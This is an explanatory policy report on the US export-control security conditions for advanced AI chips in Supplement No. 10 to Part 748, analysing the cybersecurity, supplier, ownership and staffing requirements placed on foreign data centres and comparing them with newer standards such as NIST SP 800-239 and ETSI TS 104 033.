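# Security Requirements as a Condition of Access to Advanced AI Chips

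## What the requirements are and what they are a condition for

Security requirements for access to advanced AI chips are conditions that a government places on exporting them. A foreign buyer can get the chips only if it protects them, and whatever runs on them, to a standard the government sets. The standard can cover the buyer's computer network, buildings, staff, owners and suppliers. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025), a note by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, says a US rule of January 2025 is meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while making the chips and models available to those "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations."

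The fullest written set of such conditions is Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. It is not current law, and the US government never enforced it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, published it on 15 January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which set worldwide controls on AI chips. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required exporters to comply with most of the rule by 15 May 2025, and with the supplement's paragraphs on data-centre security, AI-specific cybersecurity and staff vetting by 15 January 2026.

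Two days before the May deadline, the new administration announced in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would rescind the whole rule. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025), it argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) adds that the head of BIS told his enforcement officials not to apply it. The rule's text nonetheless remained in the federal code, where BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* still appeared in late August 2026. A new rule formally rescinded the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026 and, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains, also abolished the status that the supplement's conditions were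 attached to.

The supplement is still worth studying because it is the most detailed public statement of what a government might ask of a foreign data centre in return for chips. BIS's later *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened a route for some chips to China, requires the applicant to list the customer checks and physical security measures that the recipient has adopted. In Supplement No. 10, by contrast, BIS prescribed many of the measures itself, including a 15-minute response time for the perimeter alarm. Analysts can estimate the cost of requirements this precise, test them on difficult cases and compare them with what a capable attacker does.

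### How an export control works

BIS gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it keep a list of controlled items, prohibit unauthorised movements of them and require licences. The act covers exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which are changes of user or use inside one foreign country. US controls therefore still apply to a chip after it leaves the United States, which gives BIS influence over how a data centre in Malaysia or the Gulf is run years after delivery.

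Each controlled item has an Export Control Classification Number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and the computers and servers that contain them fall under 4A090. Paragraphs ending in ".z" cover products listed elsewhere that contain these chips. The AI Diffusion Rule added 4E091 for the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of certain advanced closed models, and the November 2026 rule deleted it.

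Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the destination, the recipient and the intended use, as well as the number. If a licence is needed, BIS reviews the application under a stated policy, which may be a presumption of denial or case-by-case review. For the H200, an Nvidia data-centre chip, the policy depends on where the chip is shipped from and to. Under the January 2026 revision, an application to ship it from the United States to a user in China gets case-by-case review, provided the exporter supplies a set of certifications. An application to ship it to China from a third country, or to a Chinese company's subsidiary outside China, faces a presumption of denial.

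A licence exception is a standing permission for shipments that fit published criteria, such as small orders. Validated end-user status instead attaches to the recipient. BIS vets a company once, and suppliers can then ship to it without a licence for each consignment. Data Center Validated End User (Data Center VEU) status, created in October 2024, applied this approach to AI chips, and the 19 numbered paragraphs of Supplement No. 10 were the terms for getting and keeping it.

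The status was worth more than saved paperwork. The AI Diffusion Rule set allocations of computing power for individual countries, and chips sent under an ordinary licence used up the host country's share. As BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains, chips sent to a validated company did not. The rule offered two versions:

- National status gave a company its own allocation in one host country. Firms from anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries could apply, with certain limits.
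- Universal status was for companies with headquarters in the United States or a short list of close partners. It let them build in many countries, with at most 25 percent of their AI computing power outside the partner countries and at most 7 percent in any single country outside them.

The applicant was the owner of the computing hardware. BIS recognised that different firms may own the building, guard it and run the network, so it required an applicant that could not vouch for everything to name the other firms, and it could ask for written assurances from them. The same kind of condition can also be imposed through an individual licence or a list of approved companies, and BIS has used both since.

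### Whom the rules exclude, and how they measure chips

Nearly every condition refers to Country Group D:5, which Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) defines as the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. The group includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others. The chip rules add Macau by name, and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that China here includes Hong Kong.

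Besides location, the chip rules depend on where a company and its ultimate parent are headquartered. The Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing firm therefore counts as Chinese, but a Singaporean company with Singaporean owners does not, no matter how many of its suppliers or engineers come from China. Supplement No. 10 addressed that gap with separate conditions on suppliers, investors, partners and staff.

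The measure of computing power is total processing performance (TPP). It starts from the most operations a chip can perform per second at a given bit depth, as Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon'* describes, and multiplies that rate, in trillions, by the number of bits. A chip that performs 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers scores 2,000 × 8 = 16,000. Chips perform more operations per second on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the number of bits makes scores at different precisions more comparable.

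One Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, also scores roughly 16,000 TPP, based on the conversion of 12 million TPP to about 750 H100s in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Under the November 2026 rule, an exporter needs a licence to supply a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from Macau or D:5 countries. The rule adds up the TPP of all the chips and counts linked sites together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a cluster between two buildings. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low, because the AI Diffusion Rule would have let exporters ship more than twice that amount without a licence by treating it as a low-volume order.

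TPP does not measure memory. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, a think-tank report, describes the H200 as essentially an H100 with more memory. The two have the same processing performance, but the H200 is better at inference, the running of a finished model. BIS apparently recognized this problem, since its January 2026 revision sets a ceiling on memory bandwidth as well as a ceiling of 21,000 TPP.

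### Four different harms

The conditions address four harms, and a measure that works against one can be useless against another.

**Diversion** is the movement of chips, after a lawful export, to a person or country not allowed to have them. In November 2026 BIS named Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as places with a higher-than-normal risk of it. Trade figures had already raised suspicion. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that the four Southeast Asian countries regularly ranked among the top ten importers of AI chips, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest. The article accepts that some of those chips probably went on to China, but it gives more weight to the simpler explanation that Chinese companies that could not buy the chips were renting them in the countries that imported them. Import statistics cannot distinguish chips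 that were diverted from chips that stayed and were rented out.

Such renting is **remote access**, the use of chips over a network by a customer who never holds them. Inspectors cannot detect it by counting chips, because the chips never leave the data centre. For years BIS advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the customer received no commodity, software or technology. It has now reversed that position, and BIS (2026) presents the new rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on physical shipment. WilmerHale doubts whether the statute gives BIS power over all of this, and points out that BIS itself had backed a bill, which Congress has not passed, to extend its authority.

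**Theft of model weights** can happen even when an operator is loyal, keeps every chip and screens every customer, because an intruder can still copy the weights. Whoever copies them can run the model on other hardware without paying to train it. To argue that a hostile user could do harm with an advanced model, BIS relied in the AI Diffusion Rule on US intelligence assessments that such models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support offensive cyber operations, and serve military intelligence and mass surveillance.

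**Sabotage or tampering** means altering the hardware or software, in transit or on site, to spy on the work, corrupt it or stop it. In a few lines of Supplement No. 10, BIS required anti-tampering measures during shipment and mechanisms to detect and defeat illicit modification. It also classed model weights as information whose secrecy, integrity and availability need the highest grade of protection.

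BIS did not sort its paragraphs by harm. The assignment below follows from what each of them asks for.

| Requirement (paragraphs of Supplement No. 10) | Diversion | Remote access | Weight theft | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on moving chips; chip counts (4–6, 10) | Yes | | | |
| Limits on training and use; monitoring of end users (7, 9, 11) | | Yes | | |
| Storage of weights; AI-specific cybersecurity (8, 15) | | Partly | Yes | Partly |
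| Baseline security of site and data (14) | Yes | | Yes | Yes |
| Shipment and disposal (16, 17) | Yes | | | Yes |
| Ownership, partners and suppliers (2, 3, 13) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Staff vetting and insider threats (18) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ownership and staffing requirements apply to the whole table because an owner or employee who serves a hostile state can do any of the four things from inside. This helps explain why the requirements include conditions that look like foreign policy as well as rules on guards and passwords.

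The requirements cover remote access the least. Paragraph 7 restricted the training of the most advanced models for customers from outside the partner countries, and paragraph 9 barred support for the military and intelligence services of embargoed countries. But BIS expressly left renting chips for inference unrestricted, and said it would restrict it only if it put equivalent limits on computing inside the United States. The November 2026 rule is much stricter on remote access. It counts the computing power supplied, whether the customer trains models or only runs them, and exempts only systems that rank or recommend content and products.

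### The layout of Supplement No. 10

The supplement has two parts. Part I (paragraphs 1 to 12) covers who may hold the status and how the holder must behave. It begins with vetting of the company's record on security and export law, its military and intelligence ties, and its technology ties. It then restricts where the chips may go. The acceptable-use requirements cover advanced training, the storage of model weights, and prohibited uses, including human rights abuses. Part I ends with documentation, auditing, reporting, and the certification procedure.

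The security requirements themselves are in Part II, paragraphs 13 to 19. They cover the company's ownership, baseline security for its site and data, software and networks, the shipment and disposal of chips, and personnel. As penalties under paragraph 19, BIS could revoke the status in one country or worldwide, and could refuse further chip allocations or licences.

The division is untidy. Ties to embargoed countries come up under vetting, ownership and personnel, and a rule on storing model weights is in Part I while the rules on guarding them are in Part II. Some paragraphs applied only to holders of universal status.

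The paragraphs also differ in how specific they are. For the data centre, BIS required compliance with FedRAMP High, attested every year by an accredited assessor. FedRAMP High is an outside standard, the strictest security baseline for cloud services sold to US civilian agencies. A visitor could check some of the physical requirements, such as the absence of windows in the server core. Other requirements are much looser. An applicant with no history of secure operation could satisfy paragraph 1 with a "credible plan", and BIS did not define what made a plan credible.

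A closing exemption excludes the intentional publication of model weights, data or code from these requirements. A developer that chose to publish its model weights broke none of the 19 conditions, although a data centre that let an intruder copy the same weights might have broken several.

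## Cybersecurity standards for the data centre

BIS based its cybersecurity requirements mostly on documents that other US agencies had already written. Paragraph 14 of Supplement No. 10 required data centres to comply with NIST SP 800-53 in a way consistent with FedRAMP High, and listed nine further controls by their codes. Paragraph 15 added an information sheet from the National Security Agency (NSA) and a set of performance goals. An operator had to consult all of these documents to work out its duties.

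### From a catalogue to a baseline

SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, is a catalogue of about a thousand safeguards, called controls, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. NIST sorts the controls into 20 families and gives each control a code. For example, AC-3 is the third control in the access-control family, and AC-3(7) is an enhancement of it, meaning a stricter or more specific version. An organisation applies only some of the controls, which it selects according to the harm that a failure would cause.

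Many controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. Under AC-3(7), for example, an operator grants access according to roles, but it decides what the roles are and who may hold them. Two data centres can therefore comply with the same control and have quite different security.

Under FIPS 199, a federal standard, an organisation rates the harm from losing the confidentiality, integrity and availability of each type of information as low, moderate or high. According to Schellman, a firm that assesses cloud services for the US government, an organisation that chooses a high rating is declaring that the loss would be catastrophic. The whole system then takes the highest rating given to any information on it. Weather data might rate low on confidentiality, because anyone may see it, but high on integrity if pilots depend on it, and the computers that hold it would then need the high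 set of controls.

BIS took this judgement away from the operator by fixing the rating of advanced model weights, and of proprietary techniques for training advanced models, at high for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The confidentiality rating addresses theft, and the integrity rating addresses secret alteration, such as an attacker adding a hidden flaw to a model. The availability rating fits the purpose of an export control less well, because it requires measures such as backups and a second processing site, which protect the operator's customers from an outage. These measures do not stop an intruder from copying the weights, and each backup is another copy to guard.

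FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, applies the same method to commercial cloud services that US agencies buy. It selects controls from the catalogue for each level and fills in many of the blanks. FedRAMP's *Rev 5 Transition Overview Presentation* lists 156 controls at the low level, 323 at moderate and 410 at high under Revision 5, the current edition of the catalogue. Ignyte, a compliance vendor, says the lists will change slightly under the rules that FedRAMP issued in June 2026, so the figure of 410 may shift.

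Those rules would complicate any attempt to revive the BIS text. FedRAMP has replaced its three levels with certification classes A to D, and Class D corresponds to High. According to Mondaq's *Time For A Change*, FedRAMP will accept no new Revision 5 applications after 11 June 2027 and plans to end existing authorisations by the end of 2028. Under the new system, providers largely define and justify their own security methods instead of following detailed requirements. BIS had cited FedRAMP High without an edition or date. If the supplement had stayed in force, BIS would have had to amend it or leave operators unsure whether the old list of 410 controls still applied.

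### The nine added controls

BIS added nine controls to the baseline:

- **AC-3(7), role-based access.** The operator attaches permissions to jobs, and a person gets them by holding the job.
- **AT-2(1), practical exercises.** Security training includes simulated incidents, such as a fake phishing email.
- **CA-8(3), tests of the building.** Testers try to get past the physical barriers at the entrances.
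- **CM-7(4), a list of banned software.** The operator lists programs that may not run and blocks them. Anything else may run.
- **CM-11(2), limits on installing software.** Only users with explicit privileged status may install programs.
- **IR-4(14), a security operations centre.** The operator maintains a team that watches its systems for attacks and responds to them.
- **PE-3(3), continuous guards.** Guards control chosen entrances at all hours.
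- **PM-3, money for security.** The operator includes security in its investment plans, documents any exceptions and makes the planned funds available.
- **PS-7, outside personnel.** Contractors follow the operator's personnel-security rules, and their employers report when someone with a badge or password leaves.

The list adds less to the FedRAMP High baseline than it appears to. PS-7 is already one of the baseline's 410 controls. CM-7(4), which blocks a list of banned programs, adds no further restriction because the baseline also includes CM-7(5), which allows only approved programs to run. PM-3 is a real addition, since it belongs to a family of organisation-wide controls that FedRAMP's baselines leave out.

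The controls also leave some values blank. FedRAMP sets these values for the controls in its own baselines, but most of the nine are outside those baselines, and BIS set no values itself. An operator could therefore decide how often testers tried to break in, whether to warn the site first, and which doors to guard. NIST notes that role-based access increases risk when a role gives access to more information than the job requires.

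Four of the nine concern staff, contractors or the building, and most of the rest would suit a bank just as well as an AI data centre. None mentions AI chips, their firmware or the network that connects them.

### Certification outside the United States

A foreign operator would have struggled to get a FedRAMP High certificate. FedRAMP certifies particular cloud services for use by US agencies, so a US cloud company can't simply extend its existing certificate to a new site abroad. Under the older route, the provider also needed an agency to sponsor it, and a data centre in the Gulf with no US government customer would have had no obvious sponsor.

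FedRAMP has since removed that obstacle for part of its programme. Schellman's *FedRAMP's Biggest Modernization in a Decade Opens New Doors* (2026) explains that providers need no agency sponsor on the new Program Certification path, part of a faster process called FedRAMP 20x. That path is not yet available at the High level. FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services* reports that FedRAMP planned only a pilot of 20x Class D, for the first or second quarter of fiscal 2027 (October 2026 to March 2027). In November, Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* that the American AI firm Perplexity was the first company to complete the full 20x process at Class C, roughly the old moderate level.

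Location is a separate difficulty because one of the High controls, SA-9(5), restricts where data and processing may be located. The control leaves the permitted locations to be filled in, and for Revision 5 FedRAMP specified the United States, its territories and places under US jurisdiction. A data centre in Malaysia can't meet that control as written, whoever owns it.

BIS required operators to follow a version of SP 800-53 that matched FedRAMP High and that someone had certified as suitable for the supplement's purposes. They also needed a yearly attestation from a FedRAMP-recognised assessor, but not FedRAMP certification. A foreign operator could in principle hire such an assessor without having any US government customer. Coalfire's *The Framework for AI Diffusion*, a notice from one of the accredited firms, offered this service. So an operator abroad could have obtained an assessor's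 statement that it met an adapted version of the standard, though probably not FedRAMP certification. In paragraph 14, BIS did not specify who would approve the adaptations. This matters a good deal because, under SA-9(5), an unadapted High baseline would have excluded most of the data centres the supplement was for.

### How paragraph 15 made advice compulsory

In paragraph 15(a), BIS required compliance with "all best practices" in *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, a 2024 information sheet from the NSA and partner agencies in allied countries. The sheet covers the whole life of a deployed AI system, and its advice includes hardening the machines that run the model, checking that nobody has altered the model files, securing the interfaces that outsiders use, limiting administrator access and preparing to recover from failures.

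BIS also required the recommended actions for every performance goal cross-referenced in the sheet. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber agency, wrote the goals as a voluntary minimum for critical infrastructure such as water plants and hospitals. They cover basics like separate accounts for administrators, phishing-resistant sign-in, and log collection.

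The NSA and CISA had published this guidance as advice, and BIS made it a condition of Data Center VEU status by referring to it. Not all of it works well as a requirement. An assessor can easily check whether administrators have separate accounts, but would find it much harder to decide whether an operator has monitored a model's behaviour closely enough to satisfy a "best practice".

The NSA also wrote its sheet mainly for organisations that run an AI model somebody else built, on their own premises or in a private cloud. When a company rents out bare servers, its customers run the models, and the company may have no right to inspect what they load. Advice about validating a model before use should therefore be addressed to the customers, and BIS did not explain how to divide the work between them and the company.

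Paragraph 15(b) required the operator to establish accountability for usage and keep records of it, including use of third-party programming interfaces and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Paragraph 11 required it to keep its compliance records for five years. Logs are especially important for detecting remote access, which chip counts miss, but BIS did not specify what a log entry had to contain. A record of the customer's name, the number of chips and the hours of use would reveal a very large rental, but not whether the customer had trained a model that needed BIS's permission or had only run an existing one.

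### A hard case: strangers on the same chips

Suppose a Malaysian company that rents AI servers to thirty customers has passed a FedRAMP High assessment. One customer runs a valuable closed model. Another is a front for a foreign intelligence service, with its paperwork in order and no visible tie to an embargoed country. The guards and the login page don't keep it out, because it has a valid account.

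One customer of a data centre could attack another in several ways, most of which are described in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). If an accelerator's memory is not properly cleared when a job ends, the next customer may be able to read the data left there. An attacker might also break out of the virtual machine or container meant to confine it and reach the host server. Or it might corrupt the other customer's work without stealing anything. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which attackers altered data in GPU memory and badly reduced a model's accuracy.

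Renting out a whole server still carries risk, because the customer has full control of the machine and may be able to plant code in the firmware that starts it up. Such code survives reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the hard drive, so it would still be there for the next customer. Servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a separate processor that lets administrators restart the machine and update its firmware remotely. It works independently of the operating system, and security software on the server may never detect an attack through it.

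FedRAMP High includes a control, SC-4, that requires the operator to prevent information from leaking between users through shared resources, which plainly include accelerator memory. But SC-4 states only an aim and gives no test for an accelerator. An assessor could therefore pass the site in good faith after examining the ordinary memory and disks and accepting the chip maker's word about the rest.

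The think tank behind the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) looked for gaps like this across the most widely used standards. It examined NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, SP 800-53, SP 800-171 and the AI Risk Management Framework, together with the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, the SOC 2 audit scheme and the control matrices of the Cloud Security Alliance. It concluded that their authors had not written them for AI training, although many of their controls remain essential. The assumptions fail in several places:

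- **Network traffic.** Ordinary defences inspect data as it enters or leaves the building. In a training cluster the heavy traffic runs between accelerators, where the operator often has no point at which to inspect or block it.
- **Management systems.** An attacker who captures the systems that control servers, firmware and the internal network can spread across a whole cluster.
- **Suppliers.** So few companies make the main AI hardware that a buyer has little power to demand better firmware.
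- **Checkpoints.** Developers save copies of a model during training so that they can recover from a crash. Each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, and the standards give these files too little protection.
- **Detection and response.** Common monitoring tools may not keep up with the volume of data, and shutting down a cluster to investigate wastes expensive computing time.
- **Emanations.** Outside classified facilities, the standards rarely deal adequately with spies who pick up signals that equipment gives off.

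The Foundation limited its study to sites with one owner and one tenant that train frontier models, so the gaps it found exist even when no other tenant shares the network. It expects other ownership models and inference to complicate the problem, so the Malaysian case should be harder than those it studied.

Its main recommendation is an overlay that starts from NIST's high-impact set of controls and adds or adapts controls for accelerators and management networks. BIS had used the same structure a year earlier, adding nine controls of its own to FedRAMP High. Those nine deal with break-in tests, contractors and budgets, while the Foundation would isolate management networks, vet firmware providers and guard checkpoint storage.

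The simplest defence for the Malaysian operator is to give each customer a separate group of servers, and to verify or rewrite the firmware before anyone else uses them. That costs money, because operators divide accelerators among customers to keep the chips in use. The operator could instead use confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted and isolated while the chip works on it, so that other customers and even the operator cannot read it.

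Confidential computing, however, makes the duty to monitor harder to meet. Guo and Tomlinson describe a "Trust Dilemma" in shared data centres, in which customers want privacy for their data, model owners want protection for their weights, and the operator needs to guard against malicious code from either. An export condition adds a fourth party, a foreign government that expects the operator to know what its customers are doing. The better the operator protects customers from its own staff, the less it can learn from its logs about how those customers use the chips.

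### What newer documents add

NIST published Guo and Tomlinson's draft, SP 800-239, on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and the draft is an early step towards them. It divides the computing environment into four zones (computing, storage, access and management) and describes the threats to them. The proposed defences include hardware that verifies firmware before it runs, continuous checks on every user and device, and human approval before a new model goes into use.

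An assessor could not certify a data centre against the draft, because it contains a threat analysis and general recommendations but no list of testable controls. It also leaves buildings, power and cooling, suppliers and staff to other work. Guo and Tomlinson wrote, eighteen months after BIS published Supplement No. 10, that AI data centres lack established standards, guidelines and best practices. For detailed controls, they intend to draw on work such as *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), which adapts SP 800-53 to scientific supercomputers.

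The European standards body ETSI has gone further on shared chips. Its *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (TS 104 033, 2026) contains a clause on isolating accelerators. A platform must prevent tenants from using resources allotted to others, and no tenant may exceed its quota. The platform must also start up securely, block remote access by accounts with full administrator powers, and have its external debugging ports disabled after manufacture. These are close to the requirements that are needed in the Malaysian case and that BIS omitted.

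Several of the stronger measures in ETSI TS 104 033 are recommendations (marked "should") rather than requirements (marked "shall"). The specification requires isolation between tenants but only recommends enforcing it in hardware, so a platform could conform while relying on software that an attacker might defeat. It also only recommends intrusion detection, a check on the model's integrity before it runs, and logs that nobody can alter afterwards. A government that copied the specification into an export condition would have to decide which of these recommendations to make compulsory.

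Neither text gives an operator any control over how a chip maker writes firmware. In 2023 the Open Compute Project, a non-profit industry body, launched the S.A.F.E. programme to address that problem at the manufacturer. Approved reviewers examine a device's hardware and firmware and publish a report. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, an article that also promotes a commercial review service, points out that S.A.F.E. set no pass mark. Buyers learned that a competent review had taken place, but had to judge from the findings whether the device was good enough.

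S.O.L.I.D., released in January 2026, sets minimum security requirements. Manufacturers must sign their firmware with cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers, and must prevent anyone from reinstalling an older, vulnerable version. A protected component called a root of trust must measure the firmware so that another machine can check it. Accelerators must meet further requirements for memory and the root of trust. Enforcement is fairly lenient. *Open Compute Project*, by Tetrel, a firm that carries out these reviews, describes the manufacturer's statement of compliance as a self-declaration, which the reviewer then examines. If a device does not meet a requirement, the reviewer can record why it is still secure.

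The documents differ in who has to follow them as well as in what they contain.

| Document | Written for | Legal force in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplement No. 10, paragraphs 14 and 15 | Operators with Data Center VEU status | None; BIS never enforced it and abolished the status |
| SP 800-53 and FedRAMP High | US agencies and firms that sell to them | Binding on them through federal rules and contracts; voluntary for others |
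| NSA sheet and CISA goals | Organisations that run AI systems; critical infrastructure | Voluntary advice |
| SP 800-239 | Operators of AI data centres | Voluntary, and still a draft when comments closed |
| ETSI TS 104 033 | Designers of AI computing platforms | Voluntary; "shall" applies to those who claim conformity |
| S.A.F.E. and S.O.L.I.D. | Makers of chips and other devices | Industry schemes that a buyer can write into a contract |

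Voluntary documents can later become legally binding. Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) says agencies may write the final version of SP 800-239 into procurement and contract terms, as they did with SP 800-53. BIS could also write it into export licences. Guo and Tomlinson seem to have had a use like this in mind, since they name exporters among the parties whose trust an operator could earn by building continuous compliance checks into the data centre from the start.

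## Independence from embargoed countries: suppliers, owners, partners and staff

FedRAMP High deals mainly with people who try to break into a system. It offers less protection against a supplier that ships altered equipment, an owner that appoints the managers, or an engineer who already has a pass to the server hall. BIS addressed those risks in Supplement No. 10 by requiring operators to be independent of Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo. It set a different test for each of four relations:

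- **Suppliers.** The operator had to eliminate its dependence on certain chips, networking equipment and telecoms products (paragraph 3).
- **Owners.** It had to be free of ownership, control or influence from an embargoed country (paragraph 13), and it had to report even small stakes (paragraph 3).
- **Partners.** It could have no ties to military or military-intelligence bodies (paragraph 2). It had to notify the US government of civilian joint ventures and follow US limits on investing in China (paragraph 3).
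- **Staff.** Some past employers ruled a person out of unescorted access to the data centre, and others led to extra vetting (paragraph 18).

BIS extended paragraphs 2, 3 and 13 to "all subsidiary and parent entities", which matters for telecoms groups. A mobile operator in the Gulf or Southeast Asia may run its network on Huawei equipment and also own a data-centre company. If the supplier rule applies to the parent, the data-centre company can't qualify until the parent replaces its Huawei base stations, even though they have nothing to do with AI chips. Paragraph 3 mentions parents at the start, but its supplier clause refers only to "the VEU", so a lawyer could argue either that the rule covers the parent or that it doesn't.

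### Which suppliers the rule covered

In paragraph 3, BIS required an operator to show that it had "eliminated supply chain dependencies" on advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, from companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The requirement also covered networking equipment from those companies, but only in four export-control categories, which include high-speed links that let many computers work as one, telecommunications systems, and equipment with strong encryption.

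The operator also had to eliminate its dependence on anything on the Covered List of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator. The list names equipment and services that US national-security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. Listed equipment can't get the FCC authorisation that most electronic devices need to be sold in the United States. By January 2025 the list covered telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, security software from the Russian company Kaspersky, and some US services of Chinese telephone companies (FCC, 2026).

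It also covered video and telecoms equipment from the Chinese firms Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera, but only for uses such as public safety and the surveillance of critical infrastructure. BIS did not explain whether a data centre in Malaysia counts as critical infrastructure, so an operator there would not have known whether to replace its Hikvision security cameras.

BIS also incorporated the decisions of the Commerce Department's programme on information and communications technology and services (ICTS). Under a 2019 executive order, Commerce can prohibit or set terms for technology transactions with companies tied to foreign adversaries. By January 2025 it had used this power against Kaspersky and against Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars. Only the Kaspersky decision was very relevant to data centres, and Kaspersky was already on the Covered List.

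An operator that promised to obey ICTS decisions was also promising to obey future ones, but few have been issued. *Another Misstep in U.S.-China Tech Security Policy* (Sherman, 2026) reports that the administration pushed out two key officials of the ICTS office in January 2026. Soon afterwards, according to The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*, the administration shelved restrictions on sales of Chinese equipment for data centres in the United States. Semafor's *Trump administration holds off on China tech curbs* (2026) links the decision to the president's planned visit to Beijing. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Trump Bans More Power Equipment* reports that, after an August order on grid equipment, the administration was again considering a ban on Chinese data-centre equipment. BIS had nevertheless asked foreign operators to give up some Chinese equipment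 that the government had not restricted in American data centres.

The Covered List, by contrast, has grown quickly, in a way that would have made paragraph 3 very hard to comply with. *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026) describes its expansion from specific high-risk suppliers to whole categories of foreign-made technology: drones, home routers, advanced robots and certain power inverters. According to Mondaq's *FCC Expands Covered List To Include Foreign-Produced Routers*, a router counts as foreign if any major stage of its design or manufacture happens outside the United States, whatever the maker's nationality.

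Because BIS had cited the list without a date, an operator in Germany, a US ally, might have had to stop depending on a German-made inverter if the supplement had stayed in force. The manufacturer could apply for an exemption, but according to Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) it would have to commit to a plan for moving production to the United States. The condition, which BIS had aimed at embargoed countries, would then have served in part to favor American factories.

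BIS never defined "dependencies". On a strict reading, an operator may have no listed products on site. On a looser one, it may keep some if it could run without them, for instance because it has a second supplier. Compliance with the strict reading is much easier to check, and the word "eliminated" seems to support it. But that reading would make an applicant remove equipment that posed little risk, and BIS gave no period for doing so. The FCC has been more lenient with American buyers. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that they may keep using the inverters they already have, and that previously authorised models may stay on sale.

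### Hard cases for the supplier rule

**Huawei accelerators beside Nvidia ones.** Huawei, which has its headquarters in Shenzhen, sells AI chips under the name Ascend. The chip clause covers Ascend chips that meet the 3A090.a threshold, which a chip reaches at 4,800 TPP. By common estimates, the Ascend 910B performs about 320 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 320 × 16 = 5,120 and it falls within the clause. An operator that fills one hall with Ascend 910Bs and another with Nvidia chips would plainly fail on the strict reading. On the looser reading, it might argue that the Nvidia hall could run alone.

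Coverage of other Huawei products is less certain. The company's small inference chips score far below the threshold, and its storage systems and ordinary servers are not obviously "telecommunications equipment", the term in the Covered List. An operator could therefore remove the Ascend 910B chips, keep model checkpoints on a Huawei storage system, and still arguably comply. This is odd because a manufacturer has a better chance of stealing model weights through a storage system that holds them than through an accelerator in another hall.

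BIS has since discouraged the use of Ascend chips by a separate legal route. On 13 May 2025, the day it announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, it issued guidance on the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. Chip designers and factories almost everywhere rely on US software or equipment, which can bring a foreign-made chip under US control under the EAR. Huawei is on the Entity List, BIS's list of parties that need a licence for US-controlled items. BIS therefore presumed that somebody had broken the rules in making the chips. Under General Prohibition Ten, a person who knows of such a violation may not buy, sell, store, service or use the product.

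BIS first announced that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world broke US export controls, then softened the wording to a warning about the risk. China's commerce ministry responded that anyone who helped carry out the measure might violate China's law against foreign sanctions. A data-centre company with business in both countries therefore risks a penalty from one of them whatever it does. BIS's guidance applies even to a company that has no American chips, so it is a prohibition rather than a condition of access. It is also narrower than paragraph 3, because it covers the chips but not Huawei's switches and routers.

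**Optical transceivers from a Chinese company.** A transceiver is a module that turns electrical signals into light and back, and a large AI cluster needs many thousands of them to connect its servers and switches. Manufacturers commonly classify ordinary modules under 5A991, a lightly controlled category that BIS did not include in paragraph 3. The Covered List doesn't apply either, unless the maker is Huawei, ZTE or one of their affiliates. BIS therefore seems to have left out most Chinese transceivers, although the term "advanced networking equipment" sounds as if it includes them.

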